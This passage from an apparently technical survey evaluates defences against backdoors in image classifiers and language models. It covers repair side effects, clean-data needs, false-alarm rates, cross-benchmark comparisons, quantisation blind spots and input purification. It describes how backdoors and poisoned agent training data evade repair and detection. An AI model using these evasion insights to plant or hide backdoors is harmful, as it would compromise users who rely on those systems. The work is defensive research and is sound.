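Two of the 48 defence papers that Xu and colleagues read in full relied on the undertrained models to claim that their method did not reduce accuracy. One of these methods, CGD, reportedly improved accuracy by 3.4 points on WaNet. When Xu and colleagues ran its code on clean twins, accuracy rose by 2.4 points with the original schedule and fell by 0.4 with the corrected one. Undertraining has less effect on rankings of defences against a single attack, because every defence starts from the same model.

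### Damage that the average hides

Overall accuracy can also hide serious damage to particular classes. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* distinguishes a model's average accuracy from how well it preserves what it could do before the repair. If A_c is the accuracy on class c, the loss for that class is

D_c = max(0, A_c before repair − A_c after repair)

A large drop in one class's accuracy has little effect on overall accuracy when there are many classes. In CIFAR-100, which has 100 equally common classes, a drop of 50 percentage points in one class lowers overall accuracy by 0.5 points. If another class gains 50 points, overall accuracy does not change.

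The study tested six repair methods, using 5% of the training set as trusted clean data. For each method, it selected the most accurate version with an attack success rate (ASR) of 10% or less, and only then examined the individual classes. The table shows some of the largest differences between the overall change and the change in the worst class. Input-Aware is an attack whose trigger varies with the image, and D3 is a repair method that moves the weights away from their original values.

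| Task | Attack | Repair | ASR after repair | Overall change (points) | Loss in the worst class (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | BadNets | ANP | 5.7% | −1.91 | 52.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Input-Aware | D3 | 0.05% | +0.72 | 25.0 |
| German traffic signs | Input-Aware | I-BAU | 0.85% | +0.69 | 25.2 |

A repaired classifier could improve overall and still become much worse at recognising one particular road sign, which would matter to a driver. The usual measures, by which the two repairs with overall gains look completely successful, could miss this.

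Checking only the attacker's target class does not protect against this, even if the user knows which class it is. The target was the worst-affected class for ANP on BadNets, but in 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair it was never the worst. Different repair methods also tended to harm different classes.

Smaller losses in the worst class are harder to interpret because CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class. Suppose a repair changes whether the model is right on 20 images in every class, with gains and losses equally likely. The worst of the 100 classes would then lose about 11 points by chance alone. Losses of 25 or 52 points are too large to explain this way, but some of the study's losses of around 10 points may be mostly noise.

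The study compares each repaired model only with the poisoned model it came from. Applying the same repair to an otherwise identical clean model would show which of these losses also occur without a backdoor.

### The amount and quality of clean data

The cost of a repair also depends on how much trusted clean data the defender has. Xu and colleagues varied this amount for ten pairs of poisoned and clean CIFAR-10 models, using their own training set-up. The table shows how much accuracy the clean models lost and how many poisoned models had their backdoor removed. In two of the rows, one fine-pruning run did not finish.

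| Trusted data, as a share of the training set | Fine-pruning: points lost | Fine-pruning: backdoors removed | Fine-tuning: points lost | Fine-tuning: backdoors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.79 | 9 of 10 | 0.28 | 0 of 10 |
| 5% | 2.17 | 9 of 9 | 0.97 | 1 of 10 |
| 20% | 1.21 | 10 of 10 | 0.72 | 6 of 10 |
| 100% | 0.28 | 9 of 9 | −0.08 | 10 of 10 |

Fine-pruning lowered accuracy by 3.79 points with 1% of the data and by 0.28 points with all of it, so the reported loss depends heavily on how much data the experimenter chooses to provide. Fine-tuning with 1% of the data lowered accuracy only slightly, but only because it changed the model too little to remove any backdoors. The last row is mostly of theoretical interest, since a defender with a complete set of clean training data could train a new model instead.

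The source of the clean data also affects how much accuracy a defence loses. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, compared several kinds of clean data, each amounting to 5% of the training set. Accuracy fell least with clean images from the model's own training data, and more with synthetic images, images with altered brightness and images from another collection. Pruning methods such as ANP were somewhat less sensitive to the data source than fine-tuning methods, probably because they change fewer weights.

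When Wei and colleagues fine-tuned models whose backdoor trigger was a faint overlay, unfamiliar images sometimes lowered the attack success rate more than familiar ones did, perhaps because they moved the weights further from their starting point. Wei and colleagues also propose learning a transformation that brings unfamiliar data closer to the suspect model's training data, which could help a user who has no access to the original data source.

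Even the random choice of clean examples can strongly affect how much a repair harms a language model's performance. Xu and colleagues tested Fine-mixing, which averages a suspect model's weights with those of the original pre-trained model and then fine-tunes the result. They repaired the same 7-billion-parameter model three times, each time with a different random sample of 2,000 clean examples. All three repairs removed the backdoor, but the reported score on a general knowledge test fell by 8.60 points in one case and rose by 0.45 and 0.70 points in the other two. A single run would therefore be a poor guide to the method's usual effect on performance.

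### The arithmetic of false alarms

As the LoRAScan example showed, even an accurate input-level detector raises mostly false alarms if triggered inputs are rare. Suppose a service receives one million queries, of which 100 contain a trigger. A detector that catches 95% of triggered inputs and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones will produce

100 × 0.95 = 95 true alarms

999,900 × 0.05 = 49,995 false alarms

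Only about one alarm in 527 is real. At two minutes per alarm, a person would need about 1,670 hours to review them all.

More generally, if π is the share of inputs that contain a trigger, d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

The next table shows the effect of lowering the false positive rate.

| False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
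|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 49,995 | 0.19% |
| 0.1% | 95 | About 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.001% | 95 | About 10 | 90% |

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, reviewing every alarm would take about 37 hours, which is feasible for many organisations. The table's assumption that the detection rate stays at 95% is optimistic, because a detector with a stricter threshold normally misses more triggers. Improving the detection rate would help much less than reducing false positives, because catching all 100 triggered inputs would add only five true alarms.

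Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same argument about computer networks. In the paper's example, a small network produces a million log records a day, about 20 of them from intrusions. Even with perfect detection, a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean that only two thirds of alarms were real. Axelsson expected security staff to start ignoring alarms if too many were false, even when there were few enough to investigate.

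Detectors for language models are often set to a much higher false positive rate. In *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, Liu and Zou (2026) test a method for text classifiers that explain their answers. The method flags an input if the explanation has unusually little in common with it. They set the threshold to reject about 5% of clean inputs, and the measured rate was at most 3.7%. At 3.7%, a million clean queries would produce about 37,000 false alarms.

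Liu and Zou describe their method as a way to choose inputs for human review, and warn against using it to block inputs automatically. In content moderation, a false alarm sent for human review delays a harmless post and takes a reviewer's time, but automatic blocking could suppress legitimate speech.

A much lower false positive rate also requires more clean data. Liu and Zou set their thresholds from 256 clean examples. At a 5% rate, about 13 of these should be above the threshold, which is enough for a rough estimate. At 0.1%, the expected number is 0.26, so the sample is almost useless for setting the threshold. A defender would need about 10,000 clean examples to expect ten above the threshold at that rate.

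### Extra queries and one-off scans

SCALE-UP makes five extra copies of each image, so a defender calls the model six times per image instead of once, or six million times for a million images. STEP adds 26 calls per recording, so a million recordings require 27 million calls.

Extra calls don't necessarily cause a long delay. Guo and colleagues found that SCALE-UP was only about 5% slower than ordinary use when the model processed all the copies in one batch. But the model still has to process six images, and a customer who pays per call pays for all six.

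The number of calls can also depend on the threat. Liu and Zou's basic check needs no extra calls if the classifier already explains its answers, but it works poorly if the attacker has also trained the model to give plausible explanations. At a 10% false positive rate, between 69% and 92% of triggered inputs still produced the attacker's label and passed the check. Their more thorough version asks the model to quote its evidence and classifies parts of the text separately. This takes up to ten more calls for each input that passes the first check, and it still let through 46% to 63% of triggered inputs.

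Scanning a whole model takes many calls at the start but adds none to later queries. AEVA needs at least 720,000 calls to make one round of gradient estimates for a CIFAR-10 classifier. If it took ten rounds, the 7.2 million calls would equal the extra calls SCALE-UP makes for 1.44 million images. The scan would therefore take fewer calls than SCALE-UP for a busy service, but more for someone classifying a few thousand images. The user would also have to repeat the scan whenever the provider changed the model.

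False alarms are easier to manage in a scan because there are far fewer decisions. Suppose a user scans 10,000 models, of which 100 have backdoors. At AEVA's published CIFAR-10 rates, the scan would flag about 92 of those 100 and about 455 clean models, so roughly one alarm in six would be real. The user could examine each flagged model more closely or use a different model instead.

A larger query budget does not always make a scan more effective. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* measures a scan of a language model by its chance of producing at least one suspicious output in R queries. If each query has an independent probability q of setting off the backdoor, that chance is

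1 − (1 − q)ᴿ

If a prompt has a 0.1% chance of activating the backdoor on each query, 1,000 queries have a 63% chance of activating it at least once, and 5,000 have a 99% chance. But if the prompt never activates the backdoor, repeating it will not help, and the defender has to use the queries on different prompts.

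## How the families compare in the same tests

Most of the results so far come from papers that propose a defence and compare it with older ones. Three broader comparisons tested different kinds of defence under the same conditions. One covered image classifiers, another language models, and the third, a TrojAI round, scored repair and input rejection on a single scale.

### Image classifiers

Abad and colleagues tested 16 defences on handwritten digits, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, a set of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They used four network designs and five attacks: BadNets, a blended overlay, WaNet, a clean-label attack called Narcissus, and AdvDoor, whose trigger is a pattern optimised to mislead networks. They poisoned between 0.5% and 20% of the data, and also ran the defences on unpoisoned data. The 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing time.

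The table shows average results for some of the defences with 5% of the data poisoned. Each pair gives the attack success rate (ASR) and then the clean accuracy, in per cent. For undefended models, the pairs are averages over all poisoning rates.

| Method | Type | CIFAR-100, poisoned | CIFAR-100 accuracy, no poison | ImageNet-1K, poisoned | ImageNet-1K accuracy, no poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
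| No defence | | 75 / 74 | 79.9 | 74 / 71 | 69.4 |
| PDB | Suppression | 22.0 / 62.2 | 71.6 | No result | No result |
| Trap and Replace | Suppression | 17.9 / 53.3 | 55.3 | 11.0 / 14.4 | 14.7 |
| NAD | Repair | 20.5 / 61.8 | 68.3 | 50.0 / 0.1 | 0.1 |
| I-BAU | Repair | 25.9 / 38.6 | 39.6 | 4.4 / 1.7 | 1.2 |
| SCALE-UP | Input detection | 78.0 / 61.2 | 62.4 | 87.1 / 19.0 | 20.2 |
| BadExpert | Input detection | 87.9 / 82.2 | 82.4 | 69.0 / 76.9 | 78.7 |
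| Spectral Signatures | Data filtering | 79.6 / 55.0 | 69.1 | 97.7 / 15.5 | 0.1 |
| Metasift | Data filtering | 47.5 / 12.2 | 12.6 | 0.5 / 71.1 | 70.9 |

On CIFAR-100, the best suppression method, PDB, and the best repair method, NAD, performed almost equally. Both reduced ASR to just over 20% and left accuracy at about 62%. The differences within each family were larger. For example, the accuracy of I-BAU, another repair method, was 23 points below NAD's.

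The scoring method may largely explain why the two input detectors appear to have had no effect. Abad and colleagues attribute SCALE-UP's high attack success rate (ASR) to the backdoor still working on inputs that the detector let through. Detection leaves the model unchanged, so if ASR counts only accepted inputs, it can stay high even when the detector blocks most triggered inputs.

On ImageNet-1K, most methods either left the backdoor working or destroyed the model's accuracy. NAD's accuracy was 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. Its ASR of 50% probably has little to do with the backdoor. A collapsed model may give every image the same label, in which case its ASR is 100% if that label is the target and 0% otherwise.

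Metasift was the only method that scaled to the largest dataset, where it kept accuracy at about 71% and attack success rate (ASR) below 1.5% at every poisoning rate. It selects a clean subset of the data before training, so it needs the same access as poison suppression. But it was among the worst methods on CIFAR-100, with 12% accuracy, so it isn't a safe general choice.

The results behind these averages vary widely between attacks and networks. On CIFAR-100, PDB and NAD reduced ASR to 1% or less for the simpler triggers but often failed to stop Narcissus. Trap and Replace, which confines the backdoor to a part of the network that the defender then replaces, left ASR at about 7% on one convolutional network and 51% on a vision transformer.

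The mix of attacks also changes with the poisoning rate. Narcissus alters only images of the target class, and a whole CIFAR-100 class is 1% of the data, so Narcissus is missing from the results at higher rates. This probably explains why PDB's average ASR fell from 36.7% at 1% poison to 22.0% at 5%, even though more poison should make a backdoor stronger.

Many defences substantially reduced accuracy even when there was no poison. On CIFAR-100, PDB lowered accuracy by about 8 points, NAD by 12, Trap and Replace by 25 and I-BAU by 40. Like the clean twins in *TARE*, these runs measure the harm done by the defence alone. The losses are much larger than in *TARE*, where NAD lowered a clean CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by 0.3 points and I-BAU lowered it by 5.7.

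ABL shows the opposite pattern. Without poison, its accuracy here was 79.9% on CIFAR-100 and 69.7% on ImageNet-1K, almost the same as with no defence. With any poison, its accuracy on ImageNet-1K fell to 0.2% or less. *TARE*, by contrast, found that ABL destroyed most clean models, so its effect on a clean model evidently depends heavily on the implementation.

Abad and colleagues used each method's default settings, and acknowledge that this probably understates how well several defences work. A defender will notice if a defence cuts accuracy to 0.1%, and can try a lower learning rate, but won't notice if ASR stays high, because measuring it requires the trigger.

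A single run could also rank two defences in the wrong order by chance. When Abad and colleagues repeated one BadNets test ten times, clean accuracy was stable for most methods, but ASR varied widely for more than half.

Model-level detectors were tested separately, on ten poisoned models for each setting. Neural Cleanse and two newer methods detected successful BadNets and AdvDoor backdoors in several network designs, but missed Narcissus, a clean-label attack. Clean-label poison was therefore a problem for detection as well as for repair and suppression.

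### Running times and missing tests

Three defences did not finish within ten hours on ImageNet-1K: PDB, AIBD and Compatibility Clustering, which filters training data. Abad and colleagues attribute this to repeated optimisation and the clustering of large numbers of features, both of which scale poorly with dataset size. Some other runs failed because they needed more than 300 GB of memory. PDB was one of the best methods on the smaller datasets, so a developer who chooses a defence from those results alone may be unable to run it on a large dataset.

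Running time can also depend on whether the model has a backdoor. Some methods were faster on clean models, while others were slower, perhaps because they kept searching for a backdoor that wasn't there. For a user who checks or repairs every download, running time on clean models matters most.

Published papers rarely help with this comparison. Of the 183 that Abad and colleagues reviewed, only about 5% reported running time. Over 73% tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, while about 20% used ImageNet-1K. About 58% tested against adaptive attackers, who know the defence. That share is higher than the review's introduction suggests, and it was 67% among papers from security conferences.

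### Language models

In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested four defences against dirty-label and clean-label attacks on three language models. The tasks were sorting news by topic, judging the sentiment of film reviews and handling harmful requests. The triggers were a rare word, a natural phrase and a style of sentence.

BEEAR and CROW are repair methods. CROW (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a model on a small clean dataset to make its internal state change smoothly between layers. DeCE changes the training loss. RepGuard looks for unusual internal features and learns a mask that separates them from the features the task needs. The table gives the average percentage ASR after each defence.

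| Defence | Llama-3.1-8B, dirty-label | Llama-3.1-8B, clean-label | Qwen2.5-7B, dirty-label | Qwen2.5-7B, clean-label | Gemma-2-9B, dirty-label | Gemma-2-9B, clean-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEEAR | 17.3 | 90.2 | 10.6 | 84.7 | 13.9 | 87.0 |
| CROW | 15.6 | 90.6 | 10.1 | 85.2 | 13.3 | 87.6 |
| RepGuard | 91.7 | 30.6 | 84.8 | 22.4 | 87.4 | 26.8 |
| DeCE | 59.9 | 63.3 | 51.8 | 57.5 | 56.4 | 60.6 |

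BEEAR and CROW worked well only on dirty-label backdoors, and RepGuard only on clean-label ones. DeCE gave partial protection against both, but its ASR was far above the near-zero level in the DeCE paper's tests on code models. None of the four would be a good choice for a defender who doesn't know which type of backdoor the model has.

RepGuard's poor result on dirty-label attacks is surprising, given that *RepGuard* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method cut ASR by nearly 80% on average across four attacks on refusal and jailbreak tasks. Competitive bias probably doesn't explain the difference, because Chenxu Niu and Yunpeng Li co-wrote both papers.

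However, the baseline figures in the comparison appear to contain an error. The undefended ASRs are identical to the decimal place for all three models, although these are different networks that Zeng and colleagues trained separately. For a dirty-label backdoor in Llama with a rare-word trigger, the comparison gives an undefended ASR of 82.4%, but another table in the same paper gives 61.2%. An error of this kind would not explain the large contrast between dirty-label and clean-label results, but it may make small differences between methods unreliable. Zeng and colleagues also report only ASR for these four defences, so the comparison does not show how much each one reduced ordinary performance.

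### Why the defences might fail on different attacks

Zeng and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of attack store their backdoors differently. To investigate, they compared a clean model with a trojaned one, each with and without the trigger in the input. Let g be the model's score for the target label minus its score for the correct one. The part of the change in g that requires both the trigger and the poisoned weights is

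(g trojaned, trigger − g trojaned, no trigger) − (g clean, trigger − g clean, no trigger)

For one dirty-label phrase trigger in Gemma, g rose by 18.7 in total. Adding the trigger to the clean model's input raised g by 0.5, and the poisoned weights barely changed g on ordinary inputs. The remaining 18.2 appeared only when the trojaned model received the trigger.

They then used sparse autoencoders to find the internal features that contributed most to the change, and sorted these into four types by when each was active. The table shows an example of each type from Gemma, with its average activation in the four conditions, and the share of each type across all the models and tasks.

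| Type | Clean model, no trigger | Clean model, trigger | Trojaned model, no trigger | Trojaned model, trigger | Share in dirty-label attacks | Share in clean-label attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 | 47.0% | 20.8% |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 25.5% | 20.9% |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 | 19.3% | 45.9% |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 8.3% | 12.3% |

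Interaction features were the most common in all 27 dirty-label settings, while mixed features were the most common in all 27 clean-label settings. An interaction feature has almost no effect until the trigger appears, which fits the assumption behind BEEAR and CROW that a trigger causes a distinct internal change. A mixed feature also contributes to the model's normal task, which makes the backdoor harder to separate from that task. Zeng and colleagues argue that RepGuard is better suited to mixed features because it reshapes the model's internal representations.

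This explanation is plausible but incomplete. "Mixed" is the category for every feature that fails the tests for the other three, so it may combine several mechanisms. Zeng and colleagues also did not test the explanation more directly by checking whether BEEAR and CROW remove interaction features and leave mixed ones in place.

Their supporting experiment resets suspicious features while the model runs. For each feature i, they compare its average activation on the inputs to be protected with its average on a small clean set:

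sᵢ = |μᵢ(protected inputs) − μᵢ(clean set)| / (σᵢ + ε)

where σᵢ is the feature's standard deviation on the clean set and ε is a small constant. They then set the features with the highest scores to reference values from another model, an operation they call clamping. With the original pre-trained model as the reference, average ASR in Llama was at most 8.1% on any task for dirty-label attacks and 9.6% for clean-label ones. The worst single result was 28.2%, in Gemma. With a clean fine-tuned model as the reference, ASR was never above 15.4%. Clean accuracy fell by about four points at most with the pre-trained reference, and hardly at all with the fine-tuned one.

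Clamping worked on both kinds of attack, which is good evidence that the selected features help carry the backdoor. But the selection does not depend on the four types, so the experiment does not test whether the mix of types explains why the older defences failed.

Clamping is also less practical than it appears from these numbers. It requires a clean model fine-tuned for the same task, which the defender could use instead. Zeng and colleagues also report the lowest ASR they could reach without much loss of accuracy, but a defender cannot measure ASR and so could not tell when they had reached that point.

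The selection step also depends on how many inputs contain the trigger. Suppose a feature averages 14.1 on triggered inputs and 0.4 on others. If half of the protected inputs are triggered, its average is 7.25, which is easy to notice, but if only one in 10,000 is triggered, the average is 0.401 and the feature would probably not be selected.

### One score for repair and rejection

The TrojAI programme needed a score that could compare repaired models with systems that reject suspicious inputs. Reese and colleagues define fidelity as

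(ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before

The first factor is the share of the attack that the defence removes, and the second is the share of accuracy that it keeps. Clean models have no attack to remove, so their first factor is set to 1.

An image-classification round in June 2024 compared three methods. The first, weight pruning, is a simple form of repair. The other two use a separate network to compare the model's activations on a new input with its activations on 300 reference images. One rejects suspicious inputs, and the other corrects the activations so that the model gives the right answer. Correction happens while the model runs and doesn't change its weights, so it resembles clamping more than ordinary repair.

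After weight pruning, trojaned models had an ASR of 24% and an accuracy of 71%, and clean models had an accuracy of 51%. If ASR and accuracy were both close to 100% beforehand, the fidelity is

trojaned models: (1 − 0.24) × 0.71 = 0.54

clean models: 1 × 0.51 = 0.51

The average over equal numbers of trojaned and clean models is 0.52, which matches the published score. The fourth column of the next table uses the same calculation.

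| Method | ASR after | Accuracy after (trojaned models / clean models) | Calculated fidelity | Published fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight pruning | 24% | 71% / 51% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Input rejection | 20% | 84% / 91% | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Activation correction | 7% | 96% / 98% | 0.94 | 0.94 in the text, 0.97 in the table |

For activation correction, the lower figure is probably correct. The average of 96% and 98% is 97%, so the higher figure may come from leaving out the attacks that still succeeded.

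Weight pruning stopped most attacks but damaged the models so much that its fidelity was only 0.52. A defence that did nothing would average 0.5, scoring 0 on every trojaned model and 1 on every clean one.

Fidelity also treats lost accuracy and remaining attack success as interchangeable. On a trojaned model, a defence that leaves ASR at 20% without losing accuracy scores 0.8, and so does one that removes the attack completely but loses a fifth of the accuracy. The second is probably better for a bank checking identities, and the first for a website sorting holiday photographs.

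The rejection and correction networks had an advantage that most defenders lack, because their developers trained them on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of which had known backdoors, using examples with and without triggers. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* also supplied 288 image classifiers, a known share of them poisoned, for developing entries to this round. A new kind of backdoor might not resemble any of the training examples.

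Both networks also depend on the reference images. The rejection network made the right decision 81% of the time with one image and 90% with 300. In a separate test of activation correction, replacing familiar reference images with ones from another source raised ASR from 18% to 29% and lowered accuracy from 97% to about 90%.

Results for language models were much weaker. On a late-2024 leaderboard that measured accuracy with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the entry with the best fidelity, 0.52, left an average ASR of 66%. The published averages imply that about 43% of the test models were clean, so doing nothing would have given a fidelity of about 0.43. The entry with the lowest ASR, 40.5%, scored 25% on MMLU, which is what guessing among four answers would give.

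Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor without harming normal performance is still an unsolved problem. Even when a defence reduces the threat, the defender cannot be certain that it is gone. They recommend combining methods, for example by using a filter that needs little compute to pick out suspicious inputs, followed by a correction step that needs more. Kristopher Reese, the programme's manager, also told AFCEA, a defence and technology association, that training a smaller model to copy a larger one removed some triggers fairly reliably.

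### What can be compared across the tests

In all three comparisons, a defence's family mattered less than how well the particular method suited the attack, the model and the data. Clean-label attacks, such as Narcissus on image classifiers, showed this most often. But they are not harder for every defence. RepGuard handled them better than dirty-label attacks, and ABL and DBD stopped older clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10.

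The tests by Abad and colleagues and the TrojAI rounds also show why ASR is a poor measure on its own. I-BAU on ImageNet-1K and the language-model entry with an MMLU score of 25% both reduced ASR but left the model almost useless. Their low ASR may only mean that the model was too damaged to carry out the attacker's instructions.

Input detection did badly in the tests by Abad and colleagues, but beat repair in the TrojAI round. These results do not necessarily conflict, because fidelity counts blocking a triggered input as a success, whereas an ASR based on accepted inputs does not. The TrojAI detector was also trained on labelled trojaned models, and the repair method it was compared with was basic pruning.

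The settings also differed, since Abad and colleagues used defaults while Zeng and colleagues chose the best result for their own method. Clamping's 8% attack success rate and PDB's 22% therefore don't show that language models are easier to protect.

### Defences on compressed models

The precision of a model's weights can also determine whether a defence works. Developers often quantise models, storing weights at lower precision to save memory and time. A 32-bit weight can take billions of values, an 8-bit weight only 256 and a 4-bit weight only 16. *Quantization Blindspots* (Pandey and Ye, 2025) tested five defences on two ResNet-18 models with a BadNets backdoor, one trained on CIFAR-10 and the other on German traffic signs.

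| Precision | Backdoors detected, out of 10 tests | CIFAR-10: ASR / accuracy | Traffic signs: ASR / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 2 | 99.8% / 90.8% | 99.4% / 96.0% |
| 8-bit | 0 | 99.8% / 90.8% | 99.4% / 96.0% |
| 4-bit | 1 | 91.0% / 52.7% | 99.3% / 95.6% |

Neural Cleanse made all three detections. At full precision on CIFAR-10, the target label's mask size was 215.6, compared with a median of 282.1 and a median absolute deviation (MAD) of 15.4. The label's score was 66.5 / (1.4826 × 15.4) = 2.9, above the threshold of 2. With 4-bit weights, the target's score fell to 0.5. With 8-bit weights, all ten labels had a mask size of 27.9, so none stood out.

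Pandey and Ye suggest that quantisation distorts the search's optimisation landscape, but the ten identical masks point to a simpler problem. If the quantised part of the network passes back no gradient, only the penalty on mask size guides the search, and it shrinks every mask in the same way. The backdoor would then be no better hidden than before, and a search that only queries the network might still find it.

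The other four defences failed even at full precision, so their results provide no evidence about the effect of quantisation. They may have failed because of how Pandey and Ye used them. Pandey and Ye gave the defences clean data, but two of them look for poisoned examples in a dataset. STRIP is meant to check individual inputs, but in this test it flagged a model if more than 5% of held-out images scored below the 5th percentile for clean images. If those images carry no trigger, about 5% of them will score that low whether or not the model has a backdoor.

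Pandey and Ye recommend checking a model at full precision before compressing it. This is sensible for Neural Cleanse, but it can miss backdoors that stay inactive until the model is quantised, and they cite attacks of this kind. A user who plans to deploy a compressed model should therefore check both versions, using a gradient-free method for the compressed one.

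## Why users with only query access turn to detection

Many companies rent predictions from a model that somebody else trained and runs, an arrangement known as machine learning as a service (MLaaS). The usual case for detection in this setting has four premises:

1. The customer cannot change the model's weights.
2. The customer did not run the training.
3. The customer cannot see the training data.
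4. The customer can send inputs and read the outputs.

The first premise rules out model repair, and the second and third rule out poison suppression. That leaves detection, since some detectors need only the model's inputs and outputs.

Guo and colleagues use this argument to motivate SCALE-UP, a "firewall" that they say can help trace malicious inputs back as well as block them. Wang and colleagues similarly describe STEP's user as an outside auditor who first gets access to the model after deployment and sees only one label per query.

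This argument covers three families of defense and assumes that the customer acts alone. *BDFirewall* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) starts from almost the same premises but concludes that the customer should remove any trigger from an input before sending it. It objects that detectors simply discard suspicious models or inputs. A customer could also ask the provider to repair the model.

### Which users the premises describe

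All the users in the next table can send queries, but they differ in what else they can do.

| Situation | Can change the weights? | Controls training? | Sees the training data? | Families open to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat or vision API | No | No | No | Detection by queries |
| Fine-tuning API | Only through fine-tuning | Chooses the examples and perhaps a few settings | Only the fine-tuning data | Detection by queries, plus suppression and repair methods that work through the examples |
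| Downloaded open-weight model | Yes | No | Rarely | Repair, and detection with or without the weights |
| Training by a contractor who delivers the files | Yes | No | Yes, if the customer supplied it | Repair, and detection with or without the weights |

All four premises hold for an ordinary customer of a chat or vision API, who also has little control over which model processes a query. According to Li and colleagues, a provider could plant a backdoor deliberately or unknowingly train on poisoned third-party data. An attacker could also introduce a backdoor by sending the provider a harmless-looking request to delete certain training data. A hosted model could therefore pass a scan in March and have a backdoor in April, which is a reason to check inputs continuously.

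With a fine-tuning API, the customer uploads examples and the provider trains a private copy of its model on them. The customer can filter those examples for poison or add P2P's altered copies. The customer can also change the weights indirectly, and so could in principle run the dummy-backdoor repair by Iwahana and colleagues, which consists of two rounds of ordinary fine-tuning on chosen examples. However, the provider might block the first round, which trains the model to comply with harmful requests.

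Customers who supply their own data can still include poisoned examples by accident. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) warn in *Malice in Agentland* that when developers fine-tune agents on records of the agents' own web browsing and tool use, those records can include text from websites that an attacker controls. ServiceNow's account of the same research, *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*, describes a simpler route, in which the attacker contributes poisoned examples to an open dataset that developers trust.

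A user who downloads an open-weight model can change every weight, so the argument for relying on detection doesn't apply. Many developers of AI agents are in this position or a stronger one. In *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft report on coding agents, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead to remote code execution, where an attacker runs commands on the victim's machine. A team that downloads a poisoned checkpoint can try to repair its weights, and a team that trains on a poisoned dataset with its own hardware can use poison suppression as well. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) also lists fine-tuned agent models from public hubs such as Hugging Face as possible carriers of backdoors.

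These users need more than ordinary security software. Microsoft recommends malware scanning as a first line of defence for downloaded models, but distinguishes malicious code in a model's files from a backdoor in its weights.

A small firm that lacks the hardware to run an open-weight model may use it through a hosting company. The firm could rent a machine for a few hours and scan a downloaded copy with full access, but it would still have to trust that the hosting company runs the same model and that compressing the model has not activated a dormant backdoor.

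A customer who hires a contractor to train a model often supplies the data, and can hold some back as trusted clean data for a later repair. But clean data does not stop a dishonest contractor from adding poison during training or editing the finished weights. Pogorelec explains that the Lazarus attack requires no retraining. An honest contractor could use poison suppression, which would help if the customer's own data contained poison. If the contractor delivers only an API, the customer cannot repair the model, which is a good reason to require the model files in the contract.

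### Cleaning the inputs

The simplest alternative to detection is input cleaning. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021) introduced ShrinkPad, which shrinks an image by a few pixels, places it at a random position in a frame of the original size, and pads the rest.

A 32 × 32 image shrunk by four pixels measures 28 × 28 and fits into the original frame in 5 × 5 = 25 positions. If the trigger is a white square in the bottom right corner, only one of these positions puts it back in that corner, and even there the square is smaller. In tests with BadNets, a blended overlay and a clean-label attack, shrinking by four pixels reduced each attack's success rate (ASR) by more than 90%.

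ShrinkPad takes only about 3 to 5 milliseconds per image, according to *Kill it with FIRE* (2026), but how often the model then classifies triggered images correctly varies widely between attacks and datasets. *Mask and Restore* (2023) found that stronger shrinking or blurring disables more triggers but also lowers clean accuracy. The customer applies the defense to every image, so this loss affects the vast majority that contain no trigger.

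An attacker can prepare for ShrinkPad by varying the trigger's position and size during training. Guo and colleagues tested ShrinkPad as a detector, which a customer can use by comparing the model's answers before and after ShrinkPad alters the image. On CIFAR-10, its AUC was 0.95 for an ordinary patch but 0.63 for a patch designed to survive such changes. It was 0.53 for slight warping and 0.51 for a faint pattern that differs between images. The average over six attacks was 0.74, compared with 0.93 for SCALE-UP.

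More elaborate methods try to restore the image after damaging the trigger. Zero-shot image purification (ZIP) blurs the image, then fills in the lost detail with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise in many small steps. Such methods can be very slow; Li and colleagues estimate that SampDetox, a related method, increases the time per image more than a thousandfold.

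Restoration can also change what the picture shows. *Mask and Restore* reports low clean accuracy for DiffPure, a diffusion method, and suggests that redrawing a face can alter the fine details a face-recognition model needs. DiffPure also left many triggers working. In *BadToken* (2025), ZIP only partly reduced the effect of a backdoor in a language model that accepts images.

BDFirewall applies a different treatment to each kind of trigger:

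1. One network looks for a patch that does not belong in the picture, and another fills the area with plausible content.
2. A separation network estimates any faint overlay across the whole image and subtracts it.
3. The method adds a little noise to disrupt triggers that are almost invisible, then removes the noise with a single diffusion step.

The method never queries the suspect model, so it adds no API charges, but it needs a small set of clean images from a similar task. In its designers' tests across 11 attacks, it reduced the attack success rate by an average of 33% compared with earlier black-box methods and ran up to 111 times faster.

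*SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate image-tagging model to guide the restoration. In the paper's example, a BadNets patch makes a classifier label a church as a dog, but the tagging model still produces tags such as "church tower" and "spire". The method blurs the image, then an image generator restores the detail using the tags and the tagging model's internal description of the image.

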